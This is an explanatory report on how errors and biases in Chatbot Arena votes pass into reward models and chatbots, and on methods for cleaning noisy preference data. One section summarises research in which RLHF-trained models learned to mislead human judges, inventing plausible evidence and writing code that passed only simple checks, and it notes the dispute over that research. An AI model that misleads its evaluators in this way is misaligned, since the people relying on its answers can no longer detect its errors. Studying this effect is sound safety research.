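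The main comparison used a reward model whose training data contained 0.7% biased pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists, more than 1% in total. Two further multi-round runs used reward models trained with less than 1% biased pairs. The experiment measured how much formatting the chatbots used, not whether their answers became less accurate, so it shows how a bias spreads from the data to the chatbot but not how much damage it does.

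### Votes or correct answers?

If votes contain systematic errors, a developer might prefer to test reward models on questions with known answers. Frick and colleagues compared testing on votes with testing on known answers in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 votes from Arena, cast by 6,120 people. The other has 2,555 prompts in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, with 32 answers to each from the same chatbot. Software checks whether each answer is correct, for instance by running a program against a set of tests.

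To find out which part better predicts how a reward model performs in training, the researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Arena. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-rated answer to every prompt with one of the other answers. They then trained one copy of Llama on each set of pairs, put all nine on Arena under uninformative names, and collected 12,190 votes on them and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024.

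The table shows each reward model's accuracy at choosing the correct answer from a pair, and the Arena score of the chatbot trained with it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Reward model | Accuracy, average of five subjects | Accuracy, programming | Chatbot's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1204 |
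| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1189 |
| None (the starting chatbot) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1172 |

The best reward model raised the chatbot's score by 38 points, enough for it to win about 55% of its battles with the original. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, although Frick and colleagues had chosen popular ones that did well on RewardBench.

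Accuracy on Arena votes predicted the final scores better than accuracy on questions with known answers. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, while the averages in the table correlate with the final scores at about 0.60. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the votes' advantage could be luck.

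It's also unsurprising that past votes predict future ones. If Arena's visitors give too much credit to headings, a reward model with the same bias will agree with their past votes and train a chatbot that wins their future ones. Frick and colleagues found some sign of this. When they applied style control to the final scores, the votes became slightly worse predictors, while the questions with known answers predicted the scores as well as before.

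InternLM2-7B chose the working program less often than chance, yet the chatbot trained with it had the third-highest Arena score. Visitors may have asked few programming questions, or liked other things that InternLM2-7B rewarded. It was a good choice for a developer who wanted a popular chatbot, but someone building a programming assistant would have had a reason to avoid it that the Arena scores didn't show.

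Programming was also where Frick and colleagues saw over-optimisation. As they gave reward models more answers to choose from, up to 32, many began to pick worse programs. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt also predicted the final scores better than its average accuracy did. They suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any area, as one would expect if training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model overrates.

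### What training on Arena data improves

In their experiment with Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. Each version was trained on a different mixture of data for the same number of steps, and the non-Arena data covered areas such as mathematics, code and other languages. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the resulting chatbots' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the chatbots on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

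| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to Arena and doesn't carry over to other tasks. The MMLU results are only weak evidence that it doesn't carry over. Accuracy hardly changed, but a multiple-choice test of knowledge wouldn't detect most improvements in how a chatbot writes or follows instructions. The small fall in accuracy isn't evidence of damage either, since the chatbot with the most Arena data scored higher than the one with 30%.

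The experiment is also weak evidence about errors in the votes. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a chatbot to imitate example answers, and involved no reward model. The gain could have come as much from Arena's prompts as from its voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with recent data can train a chatbot on some of the questions that visitors will ask next. That is a problem for a ranking, but getting better at common requests is still a useful improvement.

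LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 112% figure as evidence about scores on the real site because the experiment used ArenaHard. That benchmark has only 500 prompts, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters.

This objection is sound about the size of the gain. On Arena's rating scale, raising a win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 200 points, and nobody has shown that visitors' votes would raise the rating that much. Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it might not hold for a chatbot trained on the same kind of data as the test. LMArena doesn't offer its own experiment with human voters, so the true gain remains unknown.

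### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a company tailoring a chatbot to Arena's voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. Arena has said that Meta customised the experimental version, which fell in the ranking after the adjustment for tone and emoji. Singh and colleagues cite the episode when they warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

They also found signs of extensive private testing. Between January and March 2025, they repeatedly asked unnamed models on Arena who had made them, and replies from 27 models in the main text section named Meta. They found another 16 in the section for models that read images. These counts rely on the models' own replies, but most of the 27 gave consistent replies over many battles.

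None of this shows how Meta tuned Maverick. Meta may have trained a reward model on Arena's votes, asked for a friendlier style in its instructions to annotators, or entered many versions and kept the one voters liked most. The last method needs no training on votes. It is best-of-$n$ applied to whole chatbots, with public votes in place of a reward model, so it favours any style that voters overrate. The published evidence does not show whether the experimental Maverick was one of the 27, or whether Meta picked it this way.

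LMArena plays down the effect of choosing among many versions. It calculates that the luckiest of 50 tests would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It concludes that any larger gain must reflect a real improvement in the model. New votes do remove gains that come from luck, but a version that wins because of its cheerful tone will keep winning with new voters, so a lasting lead doesn't show that its answers are better in other respects.

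### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The most worrying possibility is that training on human approval teaches a chatbot to hide its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a reward model trained on Arena's votes. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which covers both training the reward model and using it to train the chatbot.)

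The researchers used a version of Llama 2 7B that answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. They then trained it further with the Arena-based reward model, and hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge its answers from before and after this training. The judges had the passage and three minutes per question. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and didn't know which version they were judging.

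Training barely changed the chatbot's accuracy, but the judges accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often. Their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers the judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

Wen and colleagues ran two other experiments. One used a reward model built for this question-answering task. The other was on programming, and its reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people check code.

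| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' comments suggest how the answers became more convincing. Before training, the chatbot sometimes defended one option at the start of an answer and the other at the end, which made the error easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's was more relevant and included plausible statistics. On programming tasks, the trained model's code was harder to read but passed the judges' own simple tests, even when it failed most of the full test set.

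These results fit the theory well, but their reliability is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the chatbot to exploit, and may explain a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

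Wen and colleagues had checked their training method by rewarding the chatbot for correct answers instead. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes completely broken training code less likely, but it doesn't rule out bugs in how the flawed rewards worked. According to a reader's comment under *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen defends the setup as realistic, but the reader isn't persuaded.

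The rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, so their failure to reproduce it doesn't settle the others. In a longer post about the critique, they still accept that training on human feedback gives a chatbot an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in practice. The strength of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain. Wen and colleagues' human evaluations took 150 hours in all, so repeating the remaining experiments with corrected code should be feasible.

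## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Because a mistaken vote looks like any other in the data, most repairs to a preference dataset depend on a second opinion. It can come from other reward models, a language model, similar entries in the dataset, the chatbot in training, or a small set of labels that the developer trusts. If the second opinion is wrong in the same way as the voters, the repair will leave the error in place or make it worse. (Style control needs no second opinion, but it leaves the votes unchanged.)

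### Removing or reversing suspect labels

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF with eight of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench. A reward model agreed with a label if it scored the answer the annotator preferred above the rejected one. All eight models agreed with 37% of the labels, four to seven agreed with another 37%, one to three with 19%, and none with 7%.

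One of the labels that all eight contradicted is about Christmas presents for a dog. The original annotator chose an answer that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that recommended a dog bed and toys.

Yeh and colleagues then took 40 pairs from each of these four groups and had three people judge every pair and explain their choices. The judges could say that both answers were good or both were bad, which HH-RLHF's annotators could not. The researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels from the explanations. The table shows how common each source was in three kinds of doubtful pair. The first column covers only pairs in which most of the new judges also disagreed with the original label.

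| Source | No reward model agreed with the label | Both answers were bad | The new judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criteria | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

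The study's cleaning method follows from the table. It reverses a label when no reward model's preference matches it, because most of these labels seem to be mistakes. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, it deletes pairs when only one to three reward models match the label, because both answers are often bad. It keeps everything else, including pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. The study reports that this reverses about 7% of the labels and deletes about 8% of the pairs.

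Yeh and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and another on the original data, using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 prompts, and the cleaned version won or tied 77% of the time. The rate was between 71% and 73% with three other training methods.

A win-tie rate overstates the cleaned version's advantage because it counts every tie as a success. Two equally good chatbots that tied on 20% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 60%. The cleaned version's 77% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks.

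Arena's preference pairs may benefit less from this method, because developers already leave out the battles with both-bad votes.

### Which cleaning method wins?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, none of them from Arena. For each method, they cleaned the data, trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the preferred answers, and then applied direct preference optimisation. They scored the resulting chatbot's answers with a reward model that they hadn't used for cleaning. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

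| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most of six disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse if all six disagree | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
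| Reverse if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs whose labels most of the six reward models contradicted gave the highest average score on every dataset. Removing pairs also beat reversing their labels in 16 of the benchmark's 20 direct comparisons. But on HH-RLHF, reversing labels that all six models contradicted worked better than removing those pairs, which fits the earlier study's decision to reverse the unanimous cases.

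Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs that the majority rule had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Reversing a label can't repair a poor prompt, so some of the benefit of "cleaning labels" probably comes from dropping bad prompts. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because that method ignores the labels but still raised the score substantially on two datasets.

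On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models contradicted roughly halved the score, but removing those pairs and many more raised it by a third. Some of these differences may be due to luck in individual training runs. The win-tie rates don't resolve the inconsistency, because the chatbot whose score had halved still won or tied 52.5% of its comparisons with the uncleaned version.

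The majority rule also worked well with other training methods, raising the average score in 30 of 32 cases across eight methods and four datasets. It was less reliable with other starting models, helping in 11 of 16 cases. All the failures were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and the rule helped every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

### When the committee shares a bias

The judgements of six reward models aren't necessarily independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. They also found that many reward models were easily misled by style. One with 70 billion parameters chose the better answer in 80% of RM-Bench's normal pairs but only 54% of its hard ones, where style favours the worse answer.

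If the whole committee favours long answers, filtering will strengthen that preference in the data. Suppose the longer answer won 560 of 1,000 votes. If the committee deleted 10% of those votes and 30% of the 440 votes for shorter answers, the longer answer would have 504 of the remaining 812 votes, raising its share from 56% to 62%.

Filtering can also remove a minority's preferences from the data. Suppose 70% of visitors prefer a chatty answer, 30% prefer a terse one, and nobody makes a mistake. If a committee favours the majority's choice and deletes every vote that disagrees, the cleaned data will show unanimous support for chatty answers. Yeh and colleagues kept the subjective pairs to preserve this diversity, but the majority rule in the benchmark deletes some of them.

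Filtering Arena's data with a language model would discard many sound votes. Gemini 3 Flash's choice differed from the human vote on about 32% of the Arena pairs. If 22% of the votes are wrong, the higher estimate from LMSYS's expert check, deleting those pairs would remove nearly one sound vote for every two wrong ones, even if they included every wrong vote. If 13% are wrong, most of the deleted votes would be sound.

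### Human checks and model relabelling

Liu and colleagues tried to get a better second opinion by having people guide the language models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and reduced them to 26 million in two stages. The first stage covered about a million pairs and worked as follows:

1. Annotators labelled a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final judgement was theirs.
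2. Several language models labelled other pairs. Each prompt included similar pairs with human labels as examples, and the researchers combined the models' verdicts.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these machine labels and tested it on the human ones.
4. Wherever the reward model was wrong or unsure, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs for labelling. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, while a correct prediction made with 75% confidence brought in two.
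5. They repeated the process, for eight rounds in all.

The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers kept a pair's original label if it matched their best reward model's ranking, and otherwise sent the pair to the language models. They also trained a separate reward model only on the human-checked labels and used it as another filter.

Most of the improvement came from the human checks. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding more pairs without any checks hardly helped. In an early version of the project, 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting reward model.

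When Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed the labels, and added them to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels didn't work in most of Yeh and Li's tests. It may have worked for Liu and colleagues because their process was better at identifying which labels were wrong.

These tests don't isolate the effect of cleaning Arena's votes, but one of the benchmarks uses Arena votes. On the Arena portion of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the best model trained on the 26 million pairs matched 77.3% of votes, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models tested. If 22% of votes were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would match only 78%. A score so close to that limit may mean the reward model has learned some of the voters' habits as well as their sound judgements.

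### Losses that tolerate noise

A developer can also keep every label and change the loss, so that a wrong label does less damage. The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon \log(1-p)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, so training stops widening the score gap once it reaches 2.20. This prevents extreme confidence but doesn't distinguish good votes from bad ones. In the earlier example of a mistaken click, smoothing reduces the push from the mistaken vote from 0.73 to 0.63 and the push from a correct vote from 0.27 to 0.17. The mistaken vote's push is now almost four times as strong as the correct vote's, up from almost three times without smoothing.

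In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three chatbots on UltraFeedback with label smoothing as a baseline. They compared each one with a version trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation, using seven sets of prompts. The chatbots trained with label smoothing lost 18 of the 21 comparisons. The researchers hadn't added noise to the labels, so smoothing might do better on noisier data.

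Pan and colleagues built a more selective loss from optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches the recorded ratings of answers with the reward model's predicted ratings. The cost of matching recorded rating $i$ with prediction $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a prompt and answer, $r_i$ is the recorded rating, $\hat r_j$ is the predicted one, and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two ratings are. The formula gives a small number for a match when the texts are similar and the ratings are close.

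At each training step, the software finds the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch that covers only a chosen fraction of the data, such as 80%, and updates the reward model using those matches alone. If an answer has a bad rating but the model predicts good ratings for similar answers, matching that rating would add a large mismatch, so the software tends to leave it out.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets after flipping some of the labels. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer, 11% on UltraFeedback and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best older methods achieved most of this gain, with errors only 1% to 9% higher than SelectiveRM's. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model also scored somewhat higher on three safety tests.

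SelectiveRM works best when the fraction matched is close to the fraction of correct labels, which developers can only estimate for real votes. It also uses more computing power than ordinary training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. Like Cleanlab, it may then reject the rare correct votes because they don't fit the pattern. Arena's votes would need to be converted before SelectiveRM could use them, because it learns from ratings of single answers.

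### Correcting labels during training

Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, uses the chatbot being trained, instead of a reward model, as a second opinion on each vote. For each pair, it measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, then compares this with the average pair to get a standardised value, $z$. A strongly negative $z$ means that the chatbot is learning to favour the answer that the voter rejected.

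The software turns $z$ into weights for three possible actions. It can train on the label as recorded, reverse it, or treat the pair as a tie. Apart from constants that set the starting weights, the scores for these actions are

$$\frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad -\frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad -\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

The $\tau$ values control how sharply the weights respond. If both are 1 and the three actions start equal, a $z$ of −1.5 gives 91% of the weight to reversing the label and 4.5% to each of the other two actions. The software mixes the three losses in these proportions. Because an untrained chatbot's judgements are unreliable, the software begins with ordinary training and phases the corrections in gradually. It also applies them more strongly when one action clearly dominates.

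Across 57 combinations of dataset, starting model and test prompts, PLC-DPO beat ordinary training 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In another experiment, a small chatbot trained with PLC-DPO on data with 30% of the labels flipped still won about 62% of comparisons with one trained the ordinary way on the original labels, though this test used only 80 prompts.

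The size of the gain depends on the judge. The main results use a reward model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the judge, which gave the largest PLC-DPO chatbot a 77% win rate on that small set of prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same chatbot, the rate fell to 61%. On a second set of prompts, the same change of judge lowered the rate from 61% to 57%.

PLC-DPO also reverses labels freely. It gave 26.5% of its total weight to reversal when Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, and 47% when they flipped 30%. Some of the excess may come from mistakes already in UltraFeedback, but the researchers warn against treating the weights as judgments of individual labels. If the chatbot learns a mistake early in training, the method may then reverse correct labels that contradict it. The warm-up is meant to limit this. Without it and the confidence check, the method did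 slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Learning a weight for each vote

Driss and colleagues use a small trusted dataset as the second opinion and let it decide how much each vote should count. If vote $i$ has weight $w_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, the reward model trains on

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i$$

The goal is to find the weights that give the reward model the lowest loss on the trusted data. Testing every possible set of weights would take far too long, so the software improves them step by step:

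1. It gives every vote a weight of 1.
2. It trains a small reward model on part of the data, typically a tenth.
3. It measures the reward model's loss on the trusted data.
4. It calculates how that loss would have changed if each vote had counted slightly more or less.
5. It raises the weights of the helpful votes and lowers those of the harmful ones, though never below zero.
6. It continues with the next part of the data. After a full pass, it resets the reward model, keeps the weights, and starts again.

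The fourth step is the difficult one, because the software has to work backwards through many training updates. Earlier methods usually went back through only one, and Driss and colleagues found that such short horizons gave much worse results.

The main comparison used all 155,577 Arena pairs for training. The trusted set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified people or checked against correct answers. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the reward model trained on weighted votes had a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than without weights. TRAK, the best of the methods that deleted votes instead, had a loss of 0.619.

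A reward model that gave both answers in every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693. The unweighted model's loss was about 0.68, so its predictions on these technical questions were hardly better than chance. A loss of 0.578 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 56% on a typical pair. The loss may have fallen because the reward model ranked more pairs correctly, or only because it became less overconfident.

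The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring mistaken votes, because a sound vote about a poem may also be no help in judging a physics answer. Driss and colleagues present the result as adapting the reward model to a specialised subject, which is useful but isn't the same as cleaning the data.

Deleting votes can also distort a dataset. In the full Arena data, voters preferred the shorter answer in 40% of pairs. When the filtering method TracIn kept only the tenth of pairs it scored as most useful, that share rose to 81%. The reward model trained on those pairs had a loss of 1.74, far worse than giving the two answers in every pair even odds. TRAK, another filtering method, did best when it removed only 10% of the data.

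### Bot votes and Gemini's labels

Driss and colleagues also obtained 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the site. They mixed these with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes and tested the reward models on held-out Arena votes about expert-level prompts. The flagged votes could worsen the reward model's performance, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting restored performance in almost every mixture, and the weights of the flagged votes fell during training.

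This test is more realistic than flipping labels at random, but Arena's existing checks had already caught all 10,000 votes. Cheats whose votes look like everyone else's might be harder to down-weight.

Another test compared 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash. Without weighting, the human votes alone gave the best reward model, Gemini's labels alone gave a poor one, and mixing them didn't improve on the human votes. With weighting, the mixture did best. The poor result for Gemini's labels suggests that reversing every vote a language model disagrees with may also work badly, because that amounts to replacing the votes with the model's labels. However, the test set consisted of Arena votes, so it favoured training data from the same kind of voter.

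The same problem limits what the trusted set can correct. Driss and colleagues' expert-level set contains ordinary visitors' votes on difficult prompts. If those visitors also give too much credit to headings, the method will learn to give more weight to votes with that bias. The researchers do prove, for a simplified problem, that choosing the right subset can remove a systematic error that affects half the labels. But the proof assumes that the trusted labels are right and that the software can compare every possible subset.

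A trusted set can be small. With a fixed supply of technical pairs, the researchers got the best results by using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the ordinary training data. But a small set can lead to overfitting. When the researchers used 3,000 expert-level votes to weight the full Arena data, the first few updates improved results on new votes, but later ones made them worse.

Learning the weights on about 77,000 Arena pairs took 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss of 0.635, even with a reward model of only half a billion parameters. To avoid repeating this for larger models, the researchers trained a formula with 4,609 parameters that calculates a pair's weight from its text. The small model's weights also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the formula worked on votes outside its training data.

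Four of the seven researchers work at Arena, which has an interest in showing that its votes make good training data. The other three work at Hiddenweights. Independent researchers could repeat much of the study with the public votes, but the two public releases the study used don't include the flagged bot votes.

### Which tests used real votes?

Most of these repairs have no direct test on Arena's votes. The table compares the evidence for each.

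| Repair | Training data | Source of the errors | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model committee (Yeh and colleagues) | HH-RLHF | Already in the data | GPT-4o and a reward model |
| 13 cleaning methods (Yeh and Li) | Four datasets, none from Arena | Already in the data | GPT-4o and a reward model |
| Human checks and relabelling (Liu and colleagues) | More than 40 public sources | Already in the data | Seven benchmarks, one of which uses Arena votes |
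| Optimal transport (Pan and colleagues) | Three datasets, none from Arena | Artificial flips | Original labels |
| Label correction during training (Cho and colleagues) | UltraFeedback and three other datasets | Already in the data, plus artificial flips and ties | A reward model and Claude |
| Learned weights (Driss and colleagues) | Arena votes | Already in the votes, plus flagged bot votes and Gemini's labels | New Arena votes and technical pairs |

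Most of the evaluations used language models or reward models as judges. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 pairs of answers and report strong agreement, but that is a small sample from one dataset. A chatbot trained on cleaned data could score higher with these judges without being any better for people, particularly if the reward models used for cleaning and judging were trained on similar data.

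### Collecting better votes

Arena could also prevent some errors by changing what it collects. It already labels about 5.5% of its preference data "expert" because the prompts are sophisticated and specialised. If the share is the same in the set of 155,577 pairs, a developer who trained only on pairs with this label would have fewer than 9,000. The label is also based on the prompt, so the voter may still know little about the subject.

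Asking voters for a reason would help distinguish mistakes from matters of taste. A voter who writes "B is more accurate" about a false answer has made a mistake, while one who writes "B is shorter" may just like short answers. Yeh and colleagues used such explanations to identify their six sources. But writing a reason takes effort, so fewer visitors may vote. The reasons can also be unreliable, since Wu's participants often defended answers they had rejected.

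Storing the date with every vote takes almost no effort. Developers who train on "both bad" votes could then separate older, more lenient verdicts from recent ones, or use fixed reference pairs to correct for the change. But dates don't explain why verdicts changed, and developers who keep only recent votes will have less data.

Fact-checking has the best evidence. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar batches of pairs under different conditions, and measured how much each batch improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

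| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

In an earlier check, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the first row may be due to chance, but the gain in the last row is too large for that. Arena's visitors vote under conditions much like those in the first row. Arena could offer them a search tool, but unpaid visitors have little reason to use it.

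Checking only the most doubtful votes would take less time. Yeh and colleagues suggest rechecking labels that every reward model contradicts and assigning extra annotators when the reward models disagree. If all the reward models contradicted the labels on 7% of the Arena pairs, as they did in HH-RLHF, about 11,000 pairs would need rechecking. At the three to five minutes per battle that LMSYS's graduate students took, this would take roughly 550 to 920 hours, compared with at least 8,000 for the full set. The annotators would also need to check a random sample of the remaining votes, to look for false answers that both the voters and the reward models rated higher.
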